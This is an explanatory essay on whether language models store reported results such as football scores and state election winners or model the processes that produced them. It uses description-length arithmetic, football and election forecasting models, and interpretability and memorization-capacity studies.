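# Memorizing reported outcomes versus modeling the processes that produced them

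## What it means to recall a result and what it means to model the event

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict text, and much of that text reports outcomes such as match scores, election winners and inflation figures. A model can predict such a report either because it has stored the result from another text or because it represents the event well enough to give the actual outcome a high probability. When the prediction is right, these two abilities are hard to tell apart from outside the model, but they differ a good deal in what else they allow it to predict.

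Cyprus Mail's *Haaland reaches milestone as Man City get back to winning ways* (2026), a football report of 3 December 2026, begins with Manchester City's return to form and the striker Erling Haaland "netting his 100th home goal in a comfortable". The next word is the score, 2-0, and the opponent, Leeds United, comes only after it. A predictor could supply the score by recall. Haaland scored his 100th home goal for City only once, so the phrase identifies the match, and other outlets reported the same score, among them Xinhua, in *Arsenal's Premier League lead cut to four points* (2026), and Asharq Al-Awsat, in *Haaland Makes History in Manchester City Win Over Leeds* (2026). A predictor trained on either report could have stored the score. It could instead work from the sentence and from general knowledge of football. City won at home, Haaland scored, and "comfortable" makes a one-goal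 margin unlikely. That leaves 2-0, 3-0 and 3-1 with much of the probability, which the predictor has to divide among them.

### Prediction, surprise and training

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Surprise* measures how bad the prediction was. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. For example, if the text gives the score as 2-0 and the model gave that score a probability of 25 percent, the surprise is 2 bits. It would be about 0.015 bits at 99 percent and 6.6 bits at 1 percent. (A score may span several tokens, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

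*Entropy* is the average surprise of a predictor whose probabilities match the real frequencies. The average weights each outcome's surprise by how often the outcome occurs, which gives −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. No predictor can average less than that without further information about the tosses, such as results it has read elsewhere.

The model's learning is stored in its parameters, the adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, that turn the preceding text into probabilities for the next word. Training uses gradient descent, which calculates how to change each parameter to lower the surprise on the text at hand, then moves it slightly in that direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in "Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?", on the website for their book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A doctor's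 report breaks off just before the result of an ammonia test. The model assigns a probability of 70 percent to "elevated" and 20 percent to "normal". The next word is "normal", a surprise of 2.3 bits, so training shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes "normal" more likely.

This step may adjust the model's understanding of medicine, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but it could just as well strengthen a link between this one patient's report and the word "normal". Either change makes that word more probable, and gradient descent does not separately select for changes that carry over to other patients.

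This account fits the first and largest stage of training. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, an article in The Argument, points out that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are no longer simply next-token predictors, because developers train them further.

### Four grades of knowledge about one league

The Premier League, England's top football division, has 20 clubs. Each club hosts every other club once, making 380 matches a season. A predictor could represent this league in quite different ways.

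*Lookup* means predicting a result from a stored link between the event's name and its outcome. A link for City against Leeds on 2 December 2026 gives the score, 2-0, but no prediction for the return match in Leeds. Beyond the original question, the stored score can be used only to answer rewordings of it, such as who won or whether Leeds scored.

Some facts can only be recalled. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, use a sentence about the city where Elvis Presley was born, which ends in "Tupelo". Nobody could work out that answer from an understanding of how people come to be born in particular places. Oh and Linzen argue that language models now predict the next word better than human readers partly because the models retain so much of their training text. They cite a study of reading times in which proper names of this sort were far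 more predictable for models than for people, and the gap was wider for larger models. They call such evidence preliminary and correlational, which seems right, though it is what one would expect if recall accounts for a fair share of the models' predictions.

A football score is a mixed case, because knowledge of the game narrows down the likely scores but doesn't determine the actual one. This suggests that lookup can be recognized by checking whether a model predicts the score better than such knowledge allows. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several measures of memorization. The strictest sets a separate threshold for each string, based on how well context alone can predict it, and counts the string as memorized only if the model does better than that. Suppose the best possible football model would give 2-0 a probability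 of 25%, which corresponds to 2 bits of surprise. A language model that predicts the score with only 0.015 bits of surprise, or a probability of about 99%, has probably stored it. On a single match, the model could also be overconfident and happen to be right, but this couldn't explain the same performance over a few hundred matches.

The predictor could store a *base rate* instead of scores. A base rate is the share of events of one kind that come out a given way. In the 2025–26 season up to February, according to an article on home advantage carried by the radio station Mansfield 103.2, home teams won 42 percent of top-flight matches, away teams won 31 percent, and the remaining 27 percent were draws. These percentages provide a forecast for any fixture, even between clubs that never appeared in the predictor's text. But the forecast is the same for every match, and it improves surprisingly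 little on equal probabilities. The entropy of a 42–27–31 split is 1.56 bits, while a predictor that gave each outcome one third would average 1.58. Using the base rate instead saves just under ten bits over all 380 matches.

A base rate is the simplest kind of *process model*. It summarizes how events of one kind turn out, and it also gives probabilities for events that no one has reported. A richer process model would include a *hidden quantity*, which the text never states but which affects many results. The obvious one here is team strength, which the league table measures only roughly. For example, City stood second after beating Leeds, even though they had just gone five matches without a win.

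Suppose the predictor keeps one number for each club and converts the gap between two clubs' numbers, plus an allowance for playing at home, into probabilities. Twenty numbers and the allowance are enough to give each fixture in the season its own probabilities. If they give City a 70 percent chance of beating Leeds at home, an 18 percent chance of a draw and a 12 percent chance of losing, the entropy of the match drops to 1.17 bits. A City win carries 0.51 bits of surprise, compared with 1.25 under the base rate. The predictor can also give probabilities for a pairing that hasn't been played yet this season, or estimate how likely City are to finish first.

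A process model that rates teams from past results cannot predict how City would fare if Haaland broke a leg, because its rating for City summarizes matches in which he usually played. A *causal model* is a process model that also gives the right answer when some condition of the event changes, so it has to represent what City's strength depends on. Past results without Haaland may not be enough to work this out. If City's coach rests him mainly against weak opponents, the records could show City winning more often without their best scorer, and a predictor that relied on this pattern would wrongly expect City to improve after the injury. Editing the match report doesn't show what would have happened without him either. Enzo Fernandez scored City's first goal against Leeds and Haaland the second, so deleting Haaland leaves 1-0, but another striker might have scored in the same position, and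 Leeds might have attacked more freely.

The league's one large change of conditions came in 2020–21, when the pandemic emptied the stadiums. Giles, in *Is the decrease in home wins in the Premier League*, puts the share of home wins that season at 37.9 percent, compared with a long-run share of 46 percent. A predictor using only the base rate would have kept its usual forecast for that season. A causal model in which the crowd supplies part of the home advantage would have lowered the forecast before the first match. The model would still have needed other causes, since the share also fell to 39.5 percent in a later season, outside the pandemic, which Giles wrote the article to explain.

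### Why the difference matters

Stored results end at the *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which a language model's training text contains no reports. Forecasting next year's election requires a process model, and predicting how a tax cut would affect the result requires a causal one. A high score on past elections is poor evidence that a language model has either. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which uses separate recall and forecasting prompts for past events, describes how a language model may have stored a result and still miss it when the prompt asks for a forecast.

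The difference also affects how capable a system trained on human writing can become. A system that only stored what people wrote would be limited to what they knew, but there is no obvious reason for that limit to apply if predicting reports of events leads the system to model the events themselves.

### Yudkowsky's argument and the replies

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. The essay disputes the belief that a model trained on human text must level off at human ability. Yudkowsky imagines a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The list's author can pick 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8,633, 89, 97". A model predicting the line from left to right is given 8,633 first and must find its factors. That takes about a minute for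 a number this small. If the primes are several hundred digits long, multiplying them is still quick, but no published method can factor the product in a practical amount of time. Yudkowsky grants that GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, will not manage this either. The example shows only that a predictor may need more ability than the author whose text it predicts.

Yudkowsky thinks much ordinary writing, such as news stories and the results sections of scientific papers, has the same structure, because the writers record what they observed and did not have to work it out. He says the predictor has to learn "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow", a phrase he borrows from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a similar example, in which doctors write up many cases of a new disease that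 none of them understands. The doctors only need to note that the fever came after the cough, but a model needs something like a theory of the disease to predict their notes accurately.

The order in which a text presents an event matters a great deal. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Tom Shlomi observed that texts often give the outcome before the details that led to it. If records of chess games name the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor could play better than the people in the records when given an opening line that says its side won. Match reports also tend to give the score in the first sentence and describe the goals afterward, so the predictor has to predict the score, the hard token, when it has the least context.

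Reported results therefore look like the kind of record Yudkowsky had in mind, except that, unlike his imagined list, the same result appears in many places. A predictor that has already met City's 2-0 in the Xinhua report can fill it in for the Cyprus Mail without any model of football. The list of primes would also stop being hard to predict if a second website copied it. Only the first mention reached in training requires a forecast. If a result has twenty mentions, the other nineteen can be predicted from memory, and since developers usually shuffle the training text, even the first may be a retrospective that reveals part of what happened.

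Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to the essay. He agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, but asked a question that the training objective doesn't settle, which is whether the model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *by* predicting what a person would say. He proposed a test in which the model predicts how a news story turns out, then predicts a person reasoning step by step about how it will turn out. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability consists of reasoning steps copied from human writers. Christiano expected each method to do better in some respects. He thought direct prediction would have an advantage because models pick up a good deal of tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack.

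Newspapers print previews of matches as well as reports of their results. A model that has learned from previews how pundits weigh form, injuries and home advantage can produce a sensible forecast by continuing their reasoning. This is more than lookup, since it works for matches that haven't been played yet. But the pundits worked out how those factors affect results, so the model repeats their mistakes.

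Christiano also objected to drawing conclusions from the difficulty of the task. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance, perfect play requires breaking the encryption. But a system trained on this game will play at random and win a third of the time. You can infer little about what a system learns when it performs far below perfection from how hard perfection is. Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, made the same objection using lotteries. People would profit from predicting the winning numbers, and some try, but you can't infer anything about their abilities from that.

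In a later round of reviews, one commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the title describes what GPTs are, while the argument covers only the task they are trained on. The objection seems fair as far as the wording goes. By then, Yudkowsky had endorsed a narrower reading: text prediction includes problems beyond human ability, so a model trained on it won't necessarily stop at the human level. This narrower claim survives the objections, but it leaves open how a model predicts a football score. A model can have an incentive to outdo human forecasters and still always recall the stored answer when it has one.

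Kulveit suggested treating prediction as a problem of how a system should allocate limited resources. A person's systematic errors are worth modeling because they recur, but their random errors are not. A similar distinction applies to football results. On the evening City beat Leeds, Liverpool beat Sunderland 2-1 with a goal in the fifth minute of stoppage time. The difference in strength between Liverpool and Sunderland will show up again in other matches, so a strength rating for each club is worth storing. The late goal doesn't help predict other matches, and no refinement of the model would have predicted it. The average surprise that remains under the best available process model is the *residual uncertainty*, and only lookup removes it. Whether a score is worth storing depends on how many bits it takes up and how many it saves, which can be compared exactly using description length,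 a measure from information theory.

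## The cost of storing results compared with the cost of a model

Description length measures stored results and process models on the same scale, the number of bits needed to write each down. In 1978, the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing between explanations of data this way. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) credits his paper with coining the term *minimum description length* and introducing the two-part code, which encodes a model and then encodes the data with the model's help. The best model minimizes the total length. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* writes this total as L(H) + L(D|H), where H is the hypothesis, D is the data and L is a length in bits.

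A code assigns each possible outcome a string of zeros and ones. There are only two one-bit strings and four two-bit strings, so the average length is shortest when the short strings go to likely outcomes. The ideal length for an outcome, in bits, equals its surprise. A code for a single outcome has to round this up to a whole number of bits, but the rounding becomes negligible when one code covers a long list of outcomes. The number of bits needed to record results using a model therefore equals the total surprise of those results under the model.

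Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. Another records tosses of a fair coin, and the chance of shortening it by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. The third has about four 0s for every 1, like tosses of a coin that lands heads one time in five. Such a coin has an entropy of 0.72 bits per toss, so a predictor given the bias can encode the string in about 7,200 bits. The bias is a hidden quantity that takes about 7 bits to state with useful precision and saves almost 2,800, though it doesn't help identify which tosses were heads.

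The sender and receiver have to agree on the code before they see the data. Otherwise they could give the whole string the codeword "1" and claim to have compressed it to a single bit.

### Four ways to write down the same results

Suppose a body of text reports n results and mentions each one m times. Predicting from base rates gives an average surprise of H₀ bits per result. A process model lowers the average to H₁ but takes K bits to state. For simplicity, suppose also that every mention names the event before giving the result, that all mentions of a result agree, and that the base rates take almost no bits to state.

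A predictor with neither a table nor a model incurs the base-rate surprise at every mention, for a total of n·m·H₀ bits. A table stores each result once and supplies it by lookup at later mentions, so the total is n·H₀ bits. A process model without a table needs K + n·m·H₁ bits, because its uncertainty about a match is the same on the twentieth mention as on the first. A predictor that combines the model with a table of whatever the model leaves unexplained needs K + n·H₁ bits.

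If texts mention each result more than once, a table always shortens the total, whether or not there is also a model. The remaining question is whether adding a model to the table is worthwhile. It is when K + n·H₁ is less than n·H₀, or

n(H₀ − H₁) > K.

The number of times a result is mentioned does not affect how many bits the model saves. Once the table holds a result, further mentions add no bits with or without the model, so the model can save bits only on the one copy in the table.

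The number of mentions, m, does matter when choosing between a model alone and a table alone. The model is shorter only when m is less than (H₀ − K/n)/H₁. If the model reduces the surprise only a little, this limit is close to 1, and the table is shorter from the second mention onward.

### Statistical models of football scores

The usual model of football scores goes back to a 1982 paper by the statistician M. J. Maher. In this model, each team's goals follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently at a steady rate. A team that averages λ goals scores exactly g with probability λ^g·e^(−λ)/g!. Maher treated the two teams' goals as independent and let each team's average depend on its own attack and its opponent's defense.

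Dixon and Coles (1997), in *Modelling association football scores and inefficiencies in the football betting market*, developed this approach on English league and cup matches from 1992 to 1995, hoping to find weaknesses in bookmakers' odds. *On the dependence in football match outcomes* (2021) gives their equations:

log λ = γ + α(home) + β(away)

log μ = α(away) + β(home)

Here λ and μ are the home and away teams' expected goals, α measures a team's attack, β measures how easily its defense concedes, and γ is the home advantage. Since the logarithms add, the effects multiply. Suppose an average home team scores 1.5 goals against an average visitor, who scores 1.2. If City's attack raises the home figure by 40 percent and Leeds's defense raises it by another 10 percent, City can expect 2.31 goals. If Leeds's attack and City's defense multiply the visitors' figure by 0.9 and 0.8, Leeds can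 expect 0.86. (These strengths are invented.) The probability of a 2-0 City win is then 11.2 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for two average teams, and the surprise falls from 3.7 bits to 3.2. For a 1-0 Leeds win, the surprise rises from 3.6 bits to 4.8. Including the strengths saves bits on average because wins by the favored team are more common than upsets.

Dixon and Coles also corrected for the fact that 0-0 and 1-1 occur more often than they would if the two teams' goals were independent. In *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide*, Shelopugin and Sirotkin (2026) estimated the size of this correction from a large international collection of matches. When the teams average 1.5 and 1.2 goals, their estimate adds about 0.7 percentage points to the probability of each of these draws and subtracts the same amount from 1-0 and from 0-1. Neither this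 correction nor a more elaborate nine-parameter model, in which a team that goes one goal ahead then scores less often, improved their predictions much. They concluded that the shape of the score distribution matters much less than good estimates of how many goals each team will score.

### A season in bits

Take 1.5 and 1.2 goals as the base rates for the whole league. Their sum is very close to the 2.69 goals that Shelopugin and Sirotkin report for an average match. The entropy of a score is then about 4.25 bits, and a table of all 380 scores in a season takes about 1,615 bits, or roughly 200 bytes. (Real scores are slightly more varied, because many matches are uneven, so this is a little low.)

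Fischer and Heuer (2024), in *Match predictions in soccer*, measured how much team strengths improve predictions, using more than 14,000 matches in five European leagues. For each match, they estimated the two clubs' strengths from all the other matches of the season, including later ones, and used them to predict the goal difference. Giving every match the same probabilities produced an average surprise of 2.08. A Poisson model with one number per club reduced it to 1.902. The size of these figures implies natural logarithms, so the saving of 0.178 converts to 0.257 bits a match, or about 98 bits a season.

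A full score also includes the total number of goals, but team strengths hardly helped to predict that total, so 98 bits is a reasonable estimate for scores too. It is probably a little low, because a two-part code would use strengths fitted to the whole season, including the match being encoded.

The number of bits needed to store the clubs' strengths depends on how precisely the code states them. Suppose each club gets one of eight grades, spaced 0.4 goals apart, from 1.4 goals a match worse than average to 1.4 better. A grade takes 3 bits, so 20 clubs take 60. Rounding each club's strength to the nearest grade adds less than 3 bits to the code for the season's results, so finer grades would add more bits than they save.

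With K at 60 bits, the four totals for a season are as follows.

| What the predictor has | Formula | Bits if each score appears once | Bits if each score appears 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither table nor model | n·m·H₀ | 1,615 | 32,300 |
| Table | n·H₀ | 1,615 | 1,615 |
| Model alone | K + n·m·H₁ | 1,577 | 30,400 |
| Model and table | K + n·H₁ | 1,577 | 1,577 |

For one season, using the teams' strengths saves only 38 bits after counting the bits needed to store them. For scores that appear 20 times, the table saves more than 30,000 bits, so nearly all of the compression comes from storage. Even with the strengths, the table needs 94 percent of the bits it needed without them. Fischer and Heuer attribute this unpredictability to the small number of goals in a match and to events such as red cards and injuries. They also point out that records of scoring chances predict later matches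 considerably better than records of goals do, so 3.99 bits a score is an upper estimate of the remaining uncertainty.

The result also depends on how many bits the code uses for the strengths. Grünwald gives a general rule that k adjustable numbers fitted to n observations take about (k/2)·log₂ n bits, plus a constant that does not grow with n. The observations determine each number only to within about 1/√n, so further decimal places are not worth storing. For 20 strengths and 380 matches the rule gives 86 bits, which reduces the season's net saving to 12 bits. Separate numbers for attack and defense would take 171 bits, and a single season would not save enough bits to make up for them.

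Using more than one number per club may not be worthwhile. When Fischer and Heuer added a second number, reflecting how many goals a club's matches usually produce, the average surprise about the goal difference fell from 1.902 to 1.901, well within the margin of error. *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength* (2017) compared a range of models on Premier League seasons between 2008 and 2017, and the two best used a single strength per team.

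The same rule shows how much data other regularities need. Home advantage is one number that applies to every match. At these scoring rates it saves about 0.024 bits a match, so it takes about 150 matches to save as many bits as it takes to store. The twenty strengths need about 325 matches. The correction for low-scoring draws saves so little that it needs about 3,400 matches, or nine seasons, even though the pattern is real. All three match counts leave out the rule's constant. Preferring a simple model for a small sample doesn't require believing that the world is simple, since a learner that minimizes description length may, as Grünwald notes, move to more complex models as the data grows.

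Varin and Firth (2024), in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, fitted team strengths to the opening weeks of 28 Premier League seasons and predicted whether each remaining match would be a home win, a draw or an away win. Their benchmark was the base rate, which had an average surprise of 1.53 bits. When fitted to only the first 10 or 15 weeks by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed results most probable, the strengths very often predicted worse than the benchmark.

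Ten weeks contain 100 matches, over which the clubs' strengths save about 26 bits but take at least 60 to store. Varin and Firth got much better forecasts by pulling every club's estimated strength toward the average. This is like giving short codewords to ordinary clubs and long ones to exceptional clubs, so that an estimate moves far from the average only when that saves more bits on the results than the longer codeword adds.

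Storing clubs' strengths is much more worthwhile if they last from season to season. Fischer and Heuer found no systematic change in clubs' performance within a season, but they cite earlier work showing that it changes between seasons. Relegation also replaces three Premier League clubs every year. Suppose a club that stays up keeps its grade half the time and otherwise moves up or down one grade with equal probability. Recording its new grade then takes 1.5 bits on average. With 17 such clubs and three newcomers at 3 bits each, every season after the first takes about 35 bits. Five seasons of strengths would take about 200 bits in total and save about 490.

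Dixon and Coles accounted for changing team strengths by giving older matches less weight. According to *On the dependence in football match outcomes*, they chose the discount rate that maximized the total log probability of the observed outcomes, which is the same as minimizing total surprise.

### State winners in presidential elections

A process model removes most of the uncertainty about American presidential elections. Gelman and King (1993), in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable*, begin by observing that information available months beforehand predicts the national vote to within a few percentage points, although polls can vary wildly during the campaign. Political scientists call the underlying influences, such as the state of the economy, "the fundamentals."

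The states also keep much the same order from one election to the next. *Long Range State Level 2024 Presidential Election Forecast* reports a correlation of 0.99 between the Democratic share of each state's vote in 2016 and in 2020, even though the presidency changed hands. The main difference was a fairly systematic shift. This suggests a model with one national swing for each election and one lean for each state, meaning how much more Democratic or Republican the state is than the country. A 2010 model by Kari Lock and Andrew Gelman forecast the national vote and the states' relative positions separately. The Economist's 2020 forecast built on that model, according to *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024), adding polls and allowing for correlation among the states.

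A table of the winners in the 50 states and the District of Columbia takes 51 bits if each party wins about half of the contests, since each winner then carries about 1 bit. But few of these contests are close. Ballotpedia's *Presidential battleground states, 2024* lists only seven battlegrounds, including Arizona and North Carolina. *2024 Presidential Forecast* (2024), a state-by-state model run on the night before the election, gave Donald Trump a 58 percent chance in Arizona and 56 percent in North Carolina, so each of those results still carried almost a full bit, while Alabama's carried practically none. Seven safer states in the forecast (Alaska, Alabama, Arkansas, California, Montana, Nebraska and North Dakota) average 0.1 bits, most of which comes from Alaska.

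If those seven are typical of the places outside the battlegrounds, and each battleground counts as a full bit, the map has about 11 bits of uncertainty left out of 51. The forecast probably drew on polls, so lean and swing alone would leave somewhat more uncertainty. But adding up the states separately overstates the total, because a national swing moves the battlegrounds together (Trump won all seven battlegrounds in 2024). Arizona's result should therefore reduce a predictor's uncertainty about Nevada's.

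A lean and swing model therefore saves about 40 bits per election. Storing the leans at 3 bits each would take 153 bits, and each swing must be stored too, so it takes four or five elections for the model to save as many bits as it uses. This works only because leans are so stable. The football strengths save as many bits as they use within a season, but they remove only 6 percent of the surprise.

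Even a cruder model can be shorter than a table of real election results. According to Ballotpedia, 38 states had voted for the same party four times in a row before the 2020 election. A table of those results takes 152 bits. A model that assigns each of these states a permanent party reproduces all the results with 38 bits, plus about 37 to specify which 38 of the 50 states it covers. Counting those 37 bits is fair because the states were chosen after their votes were known. The total is about half the length of the table, and the model also predicts the 2020 result correctly in all of these states except Arizona and Georgia.

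Not counting the space needed to store the leans, the election model alone gives a shorter total than a table alone for up to four mentions of each winner. For football scores, this holds only up to 1.06 mentions. A predictor that reads each state's result only two or three times could reasonably do without a table, but in football a table is already better at the second mention.

### What a model costs a neural network

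A neural network doesn't store a list of 20 grades, so the number of bits needed to describe it isn't simply the 60 above. That number depends on a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the network's parameters before training. The more probable a setting is under the prior, the fewer bits it takes to describe. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) examines two-part codes for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and stresses how much freedom there is in choosing this prior. It proves that universal two-part codes exist, which do as well as any other two-part code on every dataset, to within a constant. This guarantee is useful for very large datasets, but the constant could easily exceed the 38 bits at stake in one football season.

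For a language model, storing team strengths may also help to predict far more than results. Knowing that City are strong helps to predict previews, transfer stories and arguments between fans. If the model has already learned a club's strength because it helps to predict those texts, it can use that strength to predict scores without storing it again.

A *prequential code* sends results without sending the model. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure. The sender encodes each result using the network's current predictions, so less probable results take more bits, and both sides then train on that result before the next one is sent. Early results take extra bits because the network has not yet learned the regularities, and these extra bits count as the length of the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues,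 2026) uses this code to measure how much a network has learned.

Football ratings work in much the same way. Shelopugin and Sirotkin update each club's rating after every match and use only earlier matches to predict the next one. Nobody has to specify how good a newly promoted club is, but its first few results are predicted less well than they would be if its strength were given from the start.

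Yang and colleagues define *regret* as the length of the prequential code minus the length of the same data under the fully trained network. In their tests on two collections of small labeled photographs, regret correlated at 0.9 or higher with the gap between a network's performance on its training images and on new ones. But regret doesn't distinguish a process model from a table. If the trained network predicts all its training results almost perfectly, their length under that network is close to zero, so regret includes everything the network learned, both team strengths and individual scores.

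### Storing the remainder or the whole result

The break-even condition n(H₀ − H₁) > K assumes that the learner stores only the part of each result that its model leaves unexplained. A designed code does this automatically. Once the code includes the strengths of City and Leeds, the entry for 2-0 takes 3.2 bits instead of 3.7. A network might instead link the name of the match to the whole score, whatever its knowledge of football would have predicted. Its table would take n·H₀ bits with or without a model, so adding the model would raise the total to K + n·H₀.

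In that case the model saves nothing on stored results, so its savings on results that the network reads but doesn't retain must exceed the bits needed to store the model. If there are u of these results, with m mentions each, the condition becomes u·m·(H₀ − H₁) > K, and the number of mentions matters again. If the strengths take 60 bits to store, it would take about 230 mentions of unstored scores to save that many bits. These mentions could come from minor leagues even if the network had stored every Premier League score.

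Gradient descent gives some reason to expect networks to store remainders, at least for predictable results. Training pushes directly toward the correct answer with a strength proportional to the probability the network gave to other answers. If a network already gives Alabama's winner a probability of 99.9 percent, reading the result changes almost nothing, and a separate record of it is unlikely to form. The argument is much weaker for football scores, because the push toward 2-0 is nearly as strong when the network gives that score 11 percent as when it gives it 7.6 percent. Confirming this prediction would require measurements on real networks.

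How the network stores results matters most when its capacity is limited. A network that stored only remainders could hold more than four times as many state winners as a table of raw results of the same size, but only about 6 percent more football scores.

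## How networks store results and how many they can hold

A language model stores any facts about a match in the same parameters it uses for grammar and arithmetic, not in a separate table of results. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have traced roughly how a stored fact gets from those parameters into a prediction, and other researchers have measured how many bits the parameters can hold.

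### How a transformer recalls a fact

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares the vector to a set of sliders that the layers move up or down, each showing how strongly some property is present.

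Suppose a text reads "Erling Haaland plays international football for", and the next word is "Norway". Attention heads in the network's early layers first combine the tokens of the name. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several families of models by disrupting and restoring parts of each network to see which parts the right answer depended on. The results suggest that when a name has several tokens, knowledge about it collects at the last one. When the name is a single token, recall relies more on the token after it.

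Next, the MLPs in the middle layers add attributes associated with the name. An MLP consists of many neurons, and its output for a vector x is roughly

Σ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

where the sum runs over the neurons. Neuron i compares x with a pattern kᵢ, and f is close to zero unless they match well. When they do, the neuron adds the vector vᵢ. A neuron that responds to "Erling" and "Haaland" together could add "Norwegian", "striker" and "Manchester City" in one step. The network has to add several attributes at this point, because it reads from left to right and the text hasn't yet shown which one it will need. In practice, networks represent more properties than they have neurons, so one fact usually involves many neurons and each neuron has a part in many facts.

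Attention heads in later layers then bring the relevant attribute to the last token, where the network makes its prediction. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recent work showing that several mechanisms add together to produce this prediction. For example, one head might raise the probability of everything associated with Haaland while another raises the probability of all countries, and only "Norway" is raised by both. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that even a one-layer network without MLPs can recall facts by combining a "subject" head and a "relation" head like this. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a different construction, in which the subject's vector carries the answers to every question about it and the relation selects one. The vector's length needs to grow only with the logarithm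 of the number of subjects.

This account goes back to work from 2021 to 2023, in which Mor Geva and colleagues described MLPs as memories that match patterns and return associated content, and Kevin Meng and colleagues located individual facts in a network and edited them. Researchers later ran experiments in which they intervened on parts of a network, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites these as evidence that MLPs are the main place where attributes are added.

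The middle step remains the least understood. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to explain it neuron by neuron for one narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. They isolated five MLP layers that turned the tokens of an athlete's name into a representation of the sport, with 86 percent accuracy on a filtered set of athletes, but they mostly failed to work out how the neurons did it. This difficulty may be inherent to lookup. Nothing about the names "Michael" and "Jordan" implies basketball, so there may be no simpler steps to find between the name and the sport.

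A match score is more complicated than an athlete's sport because it depends on two clubs and a date. The vector for "Manchester City" can encode the club's stadium and manager, but the network must combine City with Leeds and 2 December to recall the 2-0 score. The mechanism probably extends to such combinations, though these studies mostly trace facts about a single subject.

### Measuring capacity

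*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured capacity by training networks on invented biographies. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender at random, then wrote them into sentences. The choices were independent, so a network could predict someone's employer only if it had memorized it. The six attributes contain 47.6 bits per person, and the name adds 4 to 14 more, depending on the number of people.

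Allen-Zhu and Li measure how much a network has learned by comparing its prediction loss with the loss from guessing uniformly among the possible values. With 263 possible employers, guessing gives a loss of about 8 bits. If a trained network averages 1 bit, it has stored roughly 7 bits about each person's employer. Allen-Zhu and Li then add up the bits for names and attributes and divide by the number of parameters.

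The networks resembled GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. After training on each fact 1,000 times, the best networks stored slightly more than 2 bits of information per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 8 after training made almost no difference to how much they stored, so the facts took up at least a quarter of the space in the rounded parameters.

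Removing every MLP didn't lower this capacity either, which is surprising if networks store facts in their MLPs. But when each fact appeared only 100 times in training, removing the MLPs reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. MLPs may learn facts faster, while attention layers can also store them if training lasts long enough.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used sequences of random tokens instead. Each sequence had 64 tokens chosen from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They trained networks on increasingly large collections of these sequences and calculated how many bits each network's predictions saved in encoding its collection. The networks stored small collections completely, but beyond a certain collection size the number of bits saved stopped rising. Morris and colleagues took this maximum as the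 network's capacity. A network with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 sequences. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for networks trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those trained with 32-bit numbers.

The two figures differ largely because the methods count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and the six attributes, whereas Morris and colleagues count everything the network has retained about its particular training sequences. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained networks on invented biographies and scored the same networks both ways. For 16-bit networks, the second method gave between 1.55 and 2.13 times as many bits as the first, a range that includes the ratio between the two published figures. The extra bits concern particular people but not the six attributes, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar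 leave open which method better captures factual knowledge.

The lower figure seems to fit results better, since a stored score is useful only if the network can connect it to the name of the match. Allen-Zhu and Li also cite earlier work in which networks that had seen each biography in a single wording could recite the text but answer almost no questions about it. This is less of a problem for a famous score, which many outlets report in their own words.

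Random tokens have no patterns to learn, so a network that has filled its capacity with them can't improve. Morris and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with real web text. The network's predictions of new text got worse as the collection grew toward the network's capacity. Once the collection exceeded that capacity, the predictions improved rapidly and the network retained less about individual passages. One explanation they mention is that a network that can't store every passage separately has to rely on what the passages have in common. With the largest collections, the network completed passages from its training text no more often than passages it had never seen, so general knowledge of language accounted for all of its apparent recall.

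Football scores have much less in common than web pages do, so a network overloaded with scores would mostly have to forget some of them or store them less accurately.

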